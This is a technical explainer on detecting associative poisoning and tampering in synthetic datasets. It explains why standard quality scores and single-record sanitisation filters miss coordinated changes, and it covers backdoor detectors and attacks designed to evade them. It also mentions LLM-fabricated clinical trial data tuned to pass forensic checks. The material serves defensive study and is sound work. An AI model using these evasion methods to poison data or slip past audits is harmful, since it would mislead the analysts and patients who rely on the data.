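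**A second generator.** The hospital could ask another team to train a different kind of generator on the same records. If the two synthetic tables disagree about smoking and coughing, at least one generator or file is faulty. In *Synthetic Data, Real Errors*, van Breugel, Qian and van der Schaar (2023) expect that separately trained generators are unlikely to make the same mistakes. The comparison requires a second round of training and access to the real records. It cannot reveal tampering with those records, because both generators would learn the altered association. It may also miss errors that two generators share because they use the same pre-trained model or software library, or that two teacher models share because they learned from each other's text.

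**Published statistics.** A national health survey might report how many smokers have a chronic cough. Such figures cost almost nothing to use, and an attacker inside the hospital can't alter them. But most published tables list averages and percentages for one feature at a time, which associative poisoning doesn't change. *Exploratory Evaluation of the Statistical Fidelity of Large Language Model-Generated Synthetic Rehabilitation Data* (2026) shows how little such tables reveal about associations. Three language models generated synthetic patients from summary statistics on real patients with hip fractures. The average age was 85.6 in the real data and between 85.6 and 85.8 in the synthetic data, but correlations and regression results that were not in the summary differed substantially from the real ones.

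The same gap limits checks on published clinical trials. In *Diagnosing fraudulent baseline data in clinical trials*, Proschan and Shaw (2020) studied the table that compares patient groups at the start of a trial. They confirmed that it is extremely difficult to prove such a table inconsistent with chance without knowing how the listed features are correlated.

Even a suitable cross-table may describe the wrong people. Hospital patients are sicker than the public, and the link between smoking and coughing may differ among them. A publisher's summary of its own dataset is also a poor reference, because the publisher may have computed it after the tampering. An attacker can also read public figures and try to make the altered data match them.

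**An expert's list of expected associations.** A lung specialist can write down which features should be linked, in which direction and roughly how strongly, and which should be unrelated. The specialist should do this before seeing the data, because it is easy to explain a pattern after seeing it. Comparing the data with the list can reveal missing links as well as surprising ones, but the work grows quickly, since forty features make 780 pairs. Mohus and colleagues suggest asking experts to check only the most extreme pairs, which takes less work but would miss a planted association of ordinary strength. Experts are also better at judging the direction of an association than its size. Few could say whether the correlation between smoking and coughing should be 0.33 or 0.25. And if an expert's beliefs come from studies of the same tainted dataset, the list will contain the dataset's errors.

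**Logical and physical constraints.** Synthetic data should not contain impossibilities, such as a patient who leaves hospital before arriving or a pedestrian with two shadows from one sun. A program can check each record for these without any real data, and a clear violation is certain to be an error. *Repurposing Image Diffusion Models for Adversarial Synthetic Structured Data* (Arthur and Schwartz, 2026) used the network from a public image generator to produce rows for the Adult census table, treating each row as a tiny picture. Every arrangement of the features in the picture scored in the mid-80s on a common measure of statistical quality, but the share of rows that broke logical rules, for example with negative capital gains, ranged from about 70% for an arbitrary arrangement to about 12% for the best one.

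Constraints hold whatever happened to the source data, provided that people write them instead of learning them from the dataset. But they don't cover most associations. No constraint forbids a smoker who doesn't cough, so someone could erase the link between smoking and coughing in the hospital's table without violating any. An exchange might still create an impossible combination with a third feature, such as a pregnant man, if the attacker didn't check for it.

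**Other suppliers and batches.** A maker of driving software could order street scenes from two suppliers with the same specification and compare how often pedestrians appear in snow, or compare this month's batch with last month's. *Bridging Distribution Shift and AI Safety* (2025) offers some support for this approach. It suggests that methods for finding associations that change between environments could help against backdoors, but doesn't test the idea on synthetic data. The comparison requires no real records, but the buyer has to pay for overlapping data, and a difference doesn't show which supplier is wrong. Honest suppliers may differ because one works in Norway and the other in Spain. If both suppliers started from the same poisoned public dataset, their data will agree and the comparison will miss the poisoning. An attacker can also shift an association slightly in each batch,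 so that the change from one month to the next is always too small to notice.

### The invented eye trial

A fabricated medical dataset shows how some of these references work in practice. In a November 2023 paper in *JAMA Ophthalmology*, Taloni, Scorcia and Giannaccare used GPT-4 to invent patients for a trial of two kinds of cornea transplant. Hanson reports in *AI’s data fakery is ‘scary’, but the problem is already huge* that the model could produce data to support a conclusion the user had chosen in advance. A news article in *Nature* warned that this would make fabrication very easy.

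Matthias Wjst, in *Can ChatGPT generate a RCT dataset that isn’t recognized by forensic experts?*, disagreed. He obtained the dataset from the researchers and found seven flaws with a short script:

- No value was missing for any patient, which almost never happens in a real trial.
- Some entries for patients' eyes were duplicated in ways that made no sense.
- Patients' names did not match their recorded sex.
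- Too many patients were exactly 17 years old.
- Surgeons had supposedly carried out planned operations at weekends.
- Visual acuity took only five different values.
- The second and third digits of two measurements did not occur equally often.

Anyone who knows how names and hospitals work can spot the mismatches between name and sex and between operation and weekday, which are impossible or unlikely relations between two features. The correlations among the medical measurements were much harder to judge. Wjst calculated them for every pair, along with a second score that also picks up nonlinear relationships, and thought the results looked good overall. He was unsure whether astigmatism should be linked to visual acuity, or to whether the eye was the left or right one. He did not expect a strong correlation between vision before and after surgery, so he would not have counted its absence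 as a flaw. He noted that a real clinical dataset would have been very helpful for comparison.

Later work found that fabricators can learn to avoid such mistakes. In *Exploring Detection Methods for Synthetic Medical Datasets Created With a Large Language Model*, Taloni, Coco and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o invent 12 datasets for three fictional eye studies. Of 304 forensic tests, 103 (34%) found signs of fabrication. The datasets again contained mismatched names and weekend visits, along with wrongly calculated ages and repeated last digits. The tests also found correlations below 0.1 between study variables, which suggests that the model filled in some columns largely independently of the others.

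The researchers then gave a customised version of the model detailed instructions for avoiding these signs. In 12 new datasets, only 14 of the 304 tests (5%) found such signs, and four datasets passed as authentic. A public list of constraints is therefore much less useful once a fabricator can include it in a prompt. The percentages are also hard to interpret without knowing how often authentic trial data fails the same tests.

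*Artificial intelligence to enhance research integrity in evidence-based medicine* (2026) also warns that fabricated patient records can be plausible enough to pass automated checks. It cites an audit in which editors of the journal *Anaesthesia* examined individual patient data from 153 trials and found false data in 44% of them.

Manipulating an existing dataset is easier than inventing one. Swapping cough entries between real patients leaves their names, birthdays, appointment dates and missing values unchanged, so most of the flaws that exposed the eye trial would not appear. The tester would have to rely on associations between medical variables, which Wjst could not judge without real data.

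### Measuring ordinary generator error

Even unmanipulated synthetic data differs from its reference, so a tester needs to know how large the difference usually is. The tester can estimate this by training the same kind of generator several times on trusted records, changing only the random seed, the number that determines the random choices during training. The tester then draws one dataset from each generator, with as many records as the suspect dataset, and measures the association in each.

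Suppose the hospital does this ten times. The correlation between smoking and coughing is 0.33 in the real records, but averages 0.27 in the ten synthetic tables, with a standard deviation of 0.04. If the results are roughly normally distributed, a new honest table should fall within

mean ± t × standard deviation × √(1 + 1/K)

about 95% of the time, where K is the number of training runs and t is 2.26 for ten runs. Here the range is 0.18 to 0.36. A supplier's table with a correlation of 0.25 is unremarkable, although it would look suspicious next to the real value of 0.33. A table with 0.10 needs an explanation.

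The tester can avoid assuming normality by ranking the results. If the suspect table has not been manipulated, the chance that it has either the lowest or the highest correlation of the K + 1 tables is 2/(K + 1). With ten runs that is 18%, which is too high a false alarm rate. Reducing it to 5% takes 39 runs. For a small table this may take an afternoon, but training 39 image generators like those Mohus and colleagues trained would occupy one graphics processor for 156 to 312 days.

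Drawing many datasets from a single generator takes less compute than training several, but it can understate how much results vary. Dufour, Efros and Pérez (2026), in *The FID Lottery*, trained 25 image generators that differed only in their seeds and drew ten sets of images from each. The image-quality score FID varied 3.2 times as much between generators as between sets from the same one. Larger models and longer training barely reduced the relative spread. They recommend reporting an error bar over several training seeds. They measured overall quality rather than associations, so the ratio may be different for a correlation. Even so, a tester who resamples only one generator would miss whatever varies between training runs.

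The baseline must also come from the same kind of generator that the supplier uses. *Reimagining Synthetic Tabular Data Generation through Data-Centric AI* (2023) found that results varied less between seeds for TabDDPM, a diffusion model for tables, than for Bayesian networks and normalizing flows. If a hospital measures its baseline with a generator that varies little between seeds, it will raise false alarms about a supplier whose generator varies more.

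Van Breugel and colleagues trained sets of up to 20 generators on the same tables to estimate how much a generator's errors affect later analysis. The uncertainty was greatest for small groups and sparse regions of the data. The range of results to expect without manipulation is therefore widest for rare features, which are also the easiest to link.

Retraining requires the real records, which a receiver usually doesn't have. Van Breugel and colleagues want publishers to release several synthetic datasets, each from a separately trained generator, so that a receiver can see the spread directly. But a dishonest provider could alter all of them in the same way. And if the source records are tainted, every retrained generator will reproduce the planted association and make it look normal.

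A provider can also exploit the spread without altering anything. It could train 20 generators normally, produce a table from each, release the one with the weakest link between smoking and coughing, and discard the rest. In the hospital's example, the weakest of 20 correlations would typically be about 0.20, which is within the range the tester accepts.

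## What standard quality scores catch and miss

Once testers have reference data, they usually start with a quality report. A program compares the synthetic dataset with a real one and summarizes the differences in a few scores. *Quality Evaluation of Synthetic Data*, a guide from GovTech Singapore, suggests two open-source tools for this, SDMetrics and mostlyai-qa. Both measure how closely a generator imitates its source, which is a different task from finding tampering.

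Two manipulations from earlier show what each score can detect. In the A and B data, altering 100 of 1,000 records raised the correlation from 0 to 0.2. In the hospital's table, swapping values between patients cut the number of smokers with a cough from 120 to 60, and the correlation between smoking and cough from 0.33 to 0. The calculations below compare each manipulated table with the correct one and ignore sampling noise unless otherwise noted.

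### Single columns

Most reports begin with one column at a time. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) statistic takes each possible value, finds the share of records at or below it in both datasets, and reports the largest gap. The Wasserstein distance is the average distance that values would have to move to turn one distribution into the other, so it also reflects how far apart the values are. The Kullback–Leibler divergence is

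Σ p(x) ln(p(x) / q(x)),

where p and q are the shares of value x in the two datasets. It grows quickly when one dataset often contains values that are rare in the other. For categories, many tools use the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between shares.

These scores detect careless tampering. When reversing 100 random cough entries raises the hospital's share of coughing patients from 20% to about 26%, the KS statistic and the Wasserstein distance are both 0.06, and the divergence is about 0.01. Swapping cough entries between patients leaves the share at 20%, so every one of these scores is exactly zero.

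*When Marginals Match but Structure Fails* (Riasat, 2026) gives an example of how much such scores can miss. Two datasets contain the same pair of bell-shaped features, X and Y, with a correlation of ρ in the first and −ρ in the second. A regression fitted to the first dataset predicts that Y rises with X, while one fitted to the second predicts that Y falls by the same amount.

### Pairs of columns

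For two categorical columns, SDMetrics' *ContingencySimilarity* compares the full table of combinations:

score = 1 − ½ Σ |synthetic share − real share|.

The A and B manipulation changes each of the four cells by 0.05, for a score of 0.90. Erasing the link between smoking and coughing changes each cell by 0.06, for a score of 0.88. Neither score looks alarming, since the documentation uses 0.92 as its example of high similarity. For two numerical columns, SDMetrics' *CorrelationSimilarity* is 1 minus half the difference in correlation, so a correlation shift of 0.2 also scores 0.90.

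The standard report may not score the pair. Since version 0.27.0, which SDMetrics (2026) released in January, it has ignored pairs without a strong trend in the real data. SDMetrics' *Quality* gives the cutoff as a correlation beyond ±0.5 for numerical columns and a Cramér's V above 0.3 for categorical ones. Cramér's V measures association from 0 to 1, and for two yes/no features it is the correlation without its sign. A and B are independent in the correct data, so the report drops the pair and the planted link doesn't affect the score. Smoking and coughing, at 0.33, are just above the cutoff, and in a reference sample of 200 patients they would fall below it by chance about a third of the time.

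The filter excludes pairs with little association because they make up most of a wide table, and easy matches on them would inflate the average. This makes the loss of a strong link easier to notice, but it hides a new link between features that should be unrelated.

Like mutual information, Cramér's V has no sign, so comparing it between datasets can miss a reversed association. SDMetrics avoids this problem for categorical columns by comparing the cells of their contingency tables.

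| Score | A and B, link added | Smoking and coughing, link erased |
|---|---|---|
| Any single-column distance | 0 | 0 |
| Difference in correlation | 0.20 | 0.33 |
| SDMetrics pair score | 0.90, but the report drops the pair | 0.88 |
| Difference in normalized mutual information | 0.03 | 0.09 |
| Accuracy of a model trained on the manipulated data | 50%, unchanged | 80%, unchanged |

### How an average hides one pair

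A dataset with 100 features has 100 × 99 / 2, or 4,950, pairs of features. If one pair's correlation shifts by 0.2 and the rest match perfectly, the mean absolute difference in correlation is 0.2 / 4,950, or about 0.00004. Widely used tools calculate slightly different averages, but the result is similar.

| Tool | What it averages | Effect of the A and B change among 100 features |
|---|---|---|
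| SDMetrics | Similarity of columns, and of pairs with a strong link in the real data | None |
| mostlyai-qa | Similarity of columns, and of all pairs | Pair average falls by 0.00002 |
| NVIDIA NeMo Safe Synthesizer | Distances between columns, differences in correlation, and distances between principal components | Mean difference in correlation rises by 0.00004 |
| synthgauge | Squared differences in correlation | Mean rises by 0.000008 |

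MOSTLY AI's *mostlyai-qa* also reports the score expected for a real sample of the same size, which helps separate sampling noise from a poor match. However, Sidorenko, Platzer and colleagues (2025) explain in *Benchmarking Synthetic Tabular Data* that the tool keeps only the ten most frequent categories in each column. If a diagnosis is not among those ten, tampering with its associations does not change the pair tables.

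NVIDIA's *Evaluation Report* compares only the first two principal components, the directions in which records vary most, though it describes this as a check on deeper structure across many columns. Among 100 otherwise unrelated features, each scaled to a variance of 1, a correlation of 0.2 between two of them creates a direction with a variance of 1.2. In 1,000 records, chance alone produces directions with variances of around 1.7, so the planted one would not be among the first two. The synthgauge library, from the UK's Data Science Campus, squares differences, which shrinks a single moderate change even further. According to its documentation, the result is not a test and has no threshold for declaring two datasets the same.

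Sampling noise makes the averages even less useful. If two unmanipulated datasets each have 1,000 records and 100 unrelated features, their pairwise feature correlations differ by about 0.036 on average. That average varies by about 0.0004 from one such comparison to the next, ten times the effect of the planted link.

Overall scores can be high even when synthetic data has lost every association between columns. Zhang (2026), in *Measuring the Dependency Gap*, drew each column independently from its real distribution, which removed all such associations. Across four datasets, this data still scored between 0.69 and 0.79 on column pairs. If the individual columns scored close to 1, the overall SDMetrics score would be between about 0.84 and 0.90. nics-dp's *Data Fidelity Assessment*, which documents another toolkit built on SDMetrics, recommends a score of at least 0.75.

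### Image scores

For images, the usual score is FID, which compares the features that a recognition network extracts. *A Study on the Evaluation of Generative Models* (2022) gives the formula as

FID = ‖μᵣ − μ_g‖² + Tr(Σᵣ + Σ_g − 2(ΣᵣΣ_g)^½),

where μᵣ and μ_g are the average features of the real and generated images, Σᵣ and Σ_g are their covariance matrices, and Tr adds up the diagonal entries of a matrix.

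FID can respond to a change in the association between features because its formula includes covariances. If the network's only features were A and B, the manipulation would give an FID of about 0.005, roughly the same as raising the frequency of one feature from 50% to 57%. But a real network produces thousands of features, and none of them needs to correspond to snow or pedestrians. If a generator puts too few pedestrians in snowy streets, the effect on FID is mixed with the effects of lighting, texture and everything else the network responds to.

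FID also ignores differences between distributions that don't affect their averages or covariances. *The Fault in Our Metrics* (2026) compares a bell-shaped distribution with one confined to a cube; their averages and covariances match, so the FID between them is zero. *A Brief History of Fréchet Distances* (2026) adds that the score depends heavily on preprocessing, the choice of network and the number of images. *Sample-Optimal Estimation of the Fréchet Inception Distance* (2026) cites a constructed example in which FID consistently ranks two distributions in the wrong order, even with 50,000 samples.

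A good FID is therefore weak evidence about any particular association, and in one of the associative poisoning experiments the poisoned models scored better than the clean ones. The maker of driving software would learn more by labelling snow and pedestrians in a sample of images and counting how many show both, only snow, only pedestrians, or neither.

### Models trained on synthetic records

Many reports include a test in which the tester trains a model on synthetic records to predict one column, then measures how well it predicts that column in real records. The result depends on the joint distribution of that column and the others, so the test can detect changes that single-column scores miss. Whether it does depends on which column the tester chooses and which performance measure they use.

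Suppose a model predicts coughing from smoking. If it is trained on the correct hospital table, it gives smokers a 40% chance of a cough and non-smokers about 11%. Both are below half, so it predicts "no cough" for everyone and is right for 80% of patients. If it is trained on the manipulated table, it gives everyone a 20% chance, so its predictions and accuracy are the same. A measure based on ranking would reveal the difference. The probability that the model ranks a random patient with a cough above a random patient without one, counting ties as half, is 0.69 with the correct table and 0.50 with the manipulated one.

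Even this ranking measure doesn't detect the manipulation of A and B. A model trained on the manipulated records learns to predict B whenever A is present. In the real records, A doesn't help predict B, so the false rule is right half the time, like any other rule.

The choice of prediction target also affects what a quality score catches. *Beyond Marginals* (Gupta, Dey and Dwivedi, 2026) proposes SynEval, a framework that requires synthetic data to achieve at least 90% of real data's performance in predicting a target column. Unless the user chooses the target, the program picks one column by a fixed rule. In a table of 100 columns, a false link between two other columns may hardly affect that prediction.

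Large losses of structure are easier to detect. When Zhang removed all dependence between columns, models trained on the resulting data became much worse at identifying the rarer class. Their F1 score, which combines the share of positive predictions that are correct with the share of true cases found, fell by 0.38 to 0.61. But among ordinary generators, which reproduced the associations between columns with smaller errors, the size of the error did not predict how much performance the trained models lost.

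Another common test trains a classifier to distinguish real records from synthetic ones. If it can't, the synthetic data gets a score near 1. The classifier is usually logistic regression, which gives each column a weight and adds the results, so it cannot detect an unusual combination of ordinary values. Zhang's data with no dependence between columns scored from 0.978 to 0.998 on this test. A classifier built from decision trees, which can combine columns, separated the same data from real records almost perfectly.

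Some important patterns also involve several records, such as a burst of payments from one account. *Synthetic Tabular Generators Fail to Preserve Behavioral Fraud Patterns* (2026) reports that generators can get acceptable results on statistical scores and prediction but reproduce patterns like these very poorly.

### Attacks that show up in the scores

The blunt attacks that Liu and colleagues tested in January 2026 show what ordinary scores can detect. The researchers flipped labels in the source data, which covered income, law students and bank loans. They also tried keeping only the most important 10%, 30% or 50% of the features. The table shows the average change from clean synthetic data. An increase of 400% means five times the clean value.

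| Change to the source data | Wasserstein distance | KS statistic | Accuracy of a neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flip 10% of labels | +388% | +405% | −3% |
| Flip 30% of labels | +284% | +396% | −4% |
| Flip 50% of labels | +295% | +376% | −44% |
| Keep 50% of features | +430% | +533% | −23% |
| Keep 30% of features | +650% | +712% | −3% |
| Keep 10% of features | +2,927% | +985% | −9% |

Anyone with the real data would notice all six attacks, but the size of the statistical change is a poor guide to how much accuracy falls. Flipping half the labels reduced accuracy about 15 times as much as flipping a tenth, even though it produced slightly smaller values on both statistical distances. The loss also depended on the model. Adding noise to the finished synthetic data lowered accuracy by 41% for logistic regression but by less than 1% for a random forest. *A Survey on Deep Learning Approaches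 for Tabular Data Generation* (2025) likewise describes statistical similarity as a poor predictor of performance on later tasks.

Random label flipping shows up in single-column scores because it changes the totals, as it did for coughs. In the income table, flipping 10% of labels raises the share of people who earn more than $50,000 from about 24% to about 29%. An attacker who flipped equal numbers in each direction would leave the share at 24% but still weaken the label's link to every other column. Liu and colleagues did not test this attack. Randomly flipping half the labels should move the share much further than flipping a tenth, yet the KS figures barely differ. These figures average percentage changes over nine combinations of dataset and generator, so a few cases with a very small clean distance could dominate them.

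### Rows made by an image generator

In May 2026, Arthur and Schwartz tested whether an attacker without a generator for tables could pass standard audits with picture-like census rows. They trained Stable Diffusion's unmodified network design on a consumer graphics card, then evaluated 5,000 rows from each of three arrangements of the features.

| Check | Arbitrary order | Grouped by correlation | Grouped by meaning |
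|---|---|---|---|
| Single columns (SDMetrics) | 84% | 92% | 90% |
| Pairs (SDMetrics) | 80% | 82% | 78% |
| Overall (SDMetrics) | 82% | 87% | 84% |
| Accuracy in predicting real incomes | 77.0% | 78.5% | 77.6% |
| F1 score for high incomes | 0.06 | 0.25 | 0.16 |
| Rows with a female husband | 10.3% | 12.6% | 7.6% |
| Rows with a negative capital gain or loss | 58.6% | 0% | 0% |

All three datasets passed the overall 80% threshold that Arthur and Schwartz applied, but they failed the checks on individual rows, and models trained on them were bad at predicting high incomes. This second failure is hard to see from the accuracy figures because a rule that predicts a low income for everyone would be right about 76% of the time, and the trained models were barely better. The highest-scoring arrangement also had the most people recorded as both female and a husband, and only 4.6% of its people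 were born abroad, compared with 10.8% in the real table.

Nobody planted an association, so these failures came from the generator's limitations. The study shows that synthetic data can have a respectable SDMetrics score despite serious errors in the relationships between features, but it doesn't show how the score would respond to a single deliberate change in otherwise good data.

### Settings that make a report more informative

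A report should list the worst pairs as well as the mean. Gupta and colleagues fail a table if any correlation between numerical columns differs by more than 0.15, so a shift of 0.2 in one pair fails even if every other pair matches. But a fixed limit doesn't suit every dataset. With 100 unrelated features and 1,000 records in each dataset, chance alone would push about four pairs past 0.15, so unmanipulated data would usually fail. With 10,000 records in each, the largest chance difference would be about 0.05. The tester should therefore compare the worst pair with the worst pair found in unmanipulated datasets of the same size.

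SDMetrics' *Quality Report API* describes a function that returns the scores behind the average. It returns no score for pairs that the report drops, so the tester has to run the pair measures directly, which apply no cutoff by default. The tester should also turn off subsampling, because otherwise the report may use only a random sample of any table with more than 50,000 rows.

Checking each subgroup separately can reveal changes that don't show up in the whole table. Suppose A and B are independent in 900 of 1,000 records, but an attacker has altered the other 100 so that A and B either both occur or both don't. The correlation is 1 in that group but only 0.1 in the whole table, which is within the limit of 0.15. If the attacker adds a positive correlation between two features among women and an equally strong negative one among men, the pair's overall table can stay exactly the same. *Heterogeneity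 and Subgrouping in Modern Statistics and AI* (2026) recommends checking quality measures for each subgroup.

Averaging across subgroups can undo the benefit of testing each one separately. Gupta and colleagues calculate a KS statistic within each group and allow a mean of up to 0.25. If the cough column is coded as 0 and 1, the hospital's manipulated table scores 0.20 for smokers and 0.09 for non-smokers. The mean is 0.14, so the table passes even though the share of smokers with a cough has halved. The tester should look at the worst group here as well, though small groups vary more by chance.

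The choice of comparison data can matter more than any of these settings. NVIDIA and MOSTLY AI both compare synthetic data with the generator's own training data, and MOSTLY AI can also use a set of held-back records. If a clerk erased the link between smoking and coughing from the records before training, synthetic data that faithfully copies the altered records gets a perfect score of 1 on that pair when compared with them, but 0.88 when compared with the original paper charts.

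## Why filtering out unusual records fails

Data sanitisation filters score each record for how unusual it is, whereas a quality report scores the whole dataset. A developer can then discard the highest-scoring records. This works well for impossible values, such as a patient's age of 212, but on the A and B data, most of the common filters would discard only records that the attacker never touched.

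### How filters score a record

Koh, Steinhardt and Liang (2018), in *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses*, tested five filters for data with two labels, such as spam and ordinary email:

- The centroid filter averages the features of all records with the same label, then measures each record's distance from that average.
- The slab filter measures this distance only along the line between the two averages.
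- The loss filter trains a model on all the data and flags the records whose labels the model predicts worst.
- The singular value filter finds the few directions that account for most of the data, and flags records with a large component outside them.
- The nearest-neighbour filter measures the distance to a record's fifth-closest neighbour.

An isolation forest needs no labels. It repeatedly splits the records at a random cut-off on a random feature. An unusual record tends to end up alone after a few splits, so each record's score depends on the number of splits needed to isolate it, averaged across many random trees.

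Other filters examine how a neural network represents the records. Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, train a network on the suspect data and take the numbers that one of its later layers computes for each record. Among records with the same label, the score of record i is

τᵢ = ((R(xᵢ) − R̄) · v)²,

where R(xᵢ) is the record's representation, R̄ is the average representation and v is the direction in which the representations vary most. They discard the highest scores, 1.5 times as many records as they think the attacker could have poisoned. The method is still in use: *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (2025) applies it to models of computer code, and *SCRUB-FL* (2026) includes it in a defence against backdoors.

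*Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering* (Chen, Carvalho and colleagues, 2018) introduced activation clustering, which uses the output of the network's last hidden layer to split the records with each label into two clusters. A cluster is suspicious if it is much smaller than the other.

All these methods assume that a bad record looks different from the good ones, either in its own features or inside a trained network. Koh and colleagues explain the intuition that poisoned data resembling clean data would hardly change the model, so the attacker has to make it unusual. This doesn't account for an attacker who makes many ordinary-looking changes in the same direction.

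### Filtering the A and B data

After the manipulation, 300 of the 1,000 records have both features, 300 have neither, 200 have only A, and 200 have only B. All 100 altered records are among the 600 in which A and B match. The table shows how the filters score these 600 records and the other 400 if B is the label and A is the only input. Higher scores are more suspicious.

| Filter | A and B match (600 records, 100 altered) | Only one feature (400 records, none altered) |
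|---|---|---|
| Centroid | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| Slab | 0.08 | 0.12 |
| Loss (logarithmic) | 0.51 | 0.92 |
| Singular value | 0 | 0 |
| Nearest neighbour | 0 | 0 |
| Spectral signature | 0.16 | 0.36 |
| Activation clustering | Larger cluster (60%) | Smaller cluster (40%) |

No filter gives the altered records a higher score than the untouched ones. An isolation forest that uses both features would also isolate the 400 records slightly more easily, because they form smaller groups. If a developer used the centroid filter to discard 5% of the records with each label, as Koh and colleagues did, all 50 discarded records would be untouched. This would strengthen the planted link, raising the correlation between A and B from 0.20 to 0.26.

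Filters can distort unmanipulated data in the same way. In the hospital's correct table, the loss filter would discard smokers without a cough and non-smokers with one, raising the correlation between smoking and cough from 0.33 to 0.40. Developers should compare a dataset's associations before and after filtering.

With more columns, the scores would vary more, but the filter would still not single out the altered records unless the changes clashed with another feature. This argument is weaker for rare features. In the earlier example with two features that each occur in 5% of records, the manipulation raises the number of records with both from about 2.5 to 12 per 1,000. These records are unusual enough for a centroid filter to flag, and about four in five of them would be altered. However, the filter would also discard such records from an honest dataset in which the two features really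 were linked.

### The limit on any single-record filter

A cleverer filter can't do much better on the A and B data. For each combination of values c, let p(c) be its share of the clean dataset, q(c) its share of the manipulated dataset, and f(c) the probability that the filter flags a record with that combination. The false positive rate is the share of records from the clean dataset that the filter flags, or Σ f(c)p(c). The true positive rate is the share it flags from the manipulated dataset, or Σ f(c)q(c). So

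true positive rate − false positive rate = Σ f(c)(q(c) − p(c)).

Since f(c) lies between 0 and 1, this sum is largest if the filter flags every record in the combinations that became more common and nothing else. Two combinations each rose from 0.25 to 0.30, so the maximum is 0.05 + 0.05, or 0.10. This maximum is called the total variation distance between the two distributions. For associative poisoning of two yes/no features, it is always twice the size of ε, so it is 0.12 for the hospital's table.

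The filter that reaches the limit flags every record in which A and B match. This is 60% of the manipulated dataset, but also 50% of the clean one. The filter catches all 100 altered records, along with 500 original records that look exactly the same. A stricter filter separates the two datasets even less. No combination is more than 1.2 times as common in the manipulated dataset as in the clean one, so a filter that flags 5% of the clean dataset can flag at most 6% of the manipulated one.

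The bound depends on all the data the filter receives. *Blind to What They Can Fix* (2026), a study of self-improving AI agents, applies the same inequality to monitors that receive only selected parts of an agent's activity. Giving a filter more columns raises the bound only if the tampering changed how those columns relate to A and B. For generated text, the same reasoning suggests that checking answers one by one may miss a slight preference spread over thousands of them.

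Garland (2026), in *AI Detectors Fail Diverse Student Populations*, considers detection when the distribution of honest data is unknown. The example is a university trying to catch AI-written essays when each student writes differently. If the false positive rate must be at most 1% for every student, and the student whose writing is closest to AI text is at a total variation distance of 0.05 from it, a detector can catch at most 6% of AI-written essays. Garland chose these numbers for illustration, but for any detector that judges a single essay by its text, the detection rate can't exceed the false positive limit plus that distance.

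### What 1,000 records show together

The A and B manipulation is easy to detect if the tester counts all the records together and knows that the features should be independent. Each of the four combinations should then contain about 250 records. The chi-square statistic adds up the squared differences from these expected counts, each divided by the expected count:

4 × 50² / 250 = 40.

If the features really were independent, the statistic would exceed 3.84 in about 5% of samples and 40 in about one in four billion.

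The evidence from each record is weak, but it accumulates. A record in which A and B match is 1.2 times as likely under the manipulated distribution as under the clean one, while a record with only one of the features is 0.8 times as likely. Multiplying these factors over 600 records of the first kind and 400 of the second gives a likelihood ratio of more than 500 million to one in favour of the manipulated distribution. A filter does not use this combined evidence because it tests each record separately.

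A small collection of records may not be enough to detect the manipulation. Garland cites a result by Chakraborty and colleagues that reliable detection takes on the order of 1/δ² independent samples, where δ is the total variation distance, or roughly 100 samples for a distance of 0.10. With 100 records, the chi-square statistic for this manipulation would be about 4, so a test at the 5% threshold would miss it about half the time.

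### Where filters work

Filters work well against crude errors and against backdoors with a fixed trigger. In experiments by Tran and colleagues, 250 mislabeled pictures with a small mark were enough to make a network misclassify more than 90% of marked test pictures. Their filter, spectral signatures, often found all the poisoned pictures. After the researchers removed the flagged pictures and retrained the network, its error rate on marked pictures was within 1% of the rate for a network trained on clean data.

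Chen and colleagues also used activation clustering to separate poisoned from clean records almost perfectly in datasets of handwritten digits, traffic signs and film reviews. Their triggers were a pattern of inverted pixels, an image of a sticky note and an invented signature at the end of a review. With 10% of the digits poisoned, activation clustering was 99.97% accurate, compared with 59% for clustering the raw images. Clustering works better on the network's activations because the trigger strongly predicts the label, so training amplifies it and the poisoned records group together.

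A weak association gives the network much less to amplify. Tran and colleagues prove that spectral signatures can separate poisoned records from clean ones if the squared distance between the two groups' averages is at least 6σ²/s, where s is the share of poisoned records and σ² is an upper limit on the variance within each group. In the manipulated data, 50 of the 500 records with B are altered, so s is 0.1. The squared distance between the averages of the altered and original records is about 0.20, but the guarantee requires about 15, or 75 times as much.

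Even some backdoors fail to form a separate group. *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (2019) tested spectral signatures on sets of 800 images, 100 of them poisoned. The method flagged 135 images in each set, but in most cases none of them was poisoned, even though the researchers had specified which category to search. Chen and colleagues saw no obvious way around activation clustering in 2018. In *Circumventing Backdoor Defenses That Are Based on Latent Separability* (2022), Qi, Xie and colleagues confirmed that poisoned records form a separate group in a wide range of existing attacks, then designed attacks that largely avoid this separation.

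### Attacks designed to pass the filters

Koh and colleagues showed in 2018 that an attacker who plans for the filters can get past them. Their attacker could add up to 3% poisoned records, and knew the clean training data, the test data and the training method. The defender used one of five filters to discard 5% of the records with each label, then trained a linear classifier on the rest. An attack counted as successful only if it substantially raised the error rate whichever filter the defender chose.

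Poisoning 3% of the data raised the error rate from 3% to 24% on the Enron spam dataset and from 12% to 29% on IMDB film reviews. Older attacks, which were not designed with filters in mind, failed.

The filters missed the poisoned records for two reasons. First, a group of similar records can evade a filter that compares each record with its neighbours, because the records in the group are close to one another, and can evade the loss and singular value filters, because the fitted model or directions adapt to the group. Second, the centroid and slab filters are more stable, because poisoning 3% of the data barely moves the averages, but they accept any record within a certain distance. The poisoned records stayed within that distance and together still pulled the classifier the wrong way. Koh and colleagues conclude that anomaly detectors suit errors that arise independently, whereas an attacker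 can coordinate many records.

Unlike associative poisoning, these attacks were meant to ruin accuracy, so a developer with a clean test set would notice an error rate of 24%. A person might also have spotted the poisoned emails, since their word counts didn't have to match any grammatical sentence. And the attacker had to design the records to get past the filters, which the A and B manipulation doesn't require.

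The results also depended on the dataset. The version of the attack that Koh and colleagues tried on images raised the error rate from 1% to 8% for dogs and fish, but had little effect on handwritten 1s and 7s. *What Distributions are Robust to Indiscriminate Poisoning Attacks for Linear Learners?* (Suya, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) found similar differences even without filters. With 3% poison, the strongest attacks raised the error rate by more than 30 percentage points on Enron and about 9 on the dogs and fish, but by less than 4 on two pairs of digits. They also had little effect on the Adult census table.

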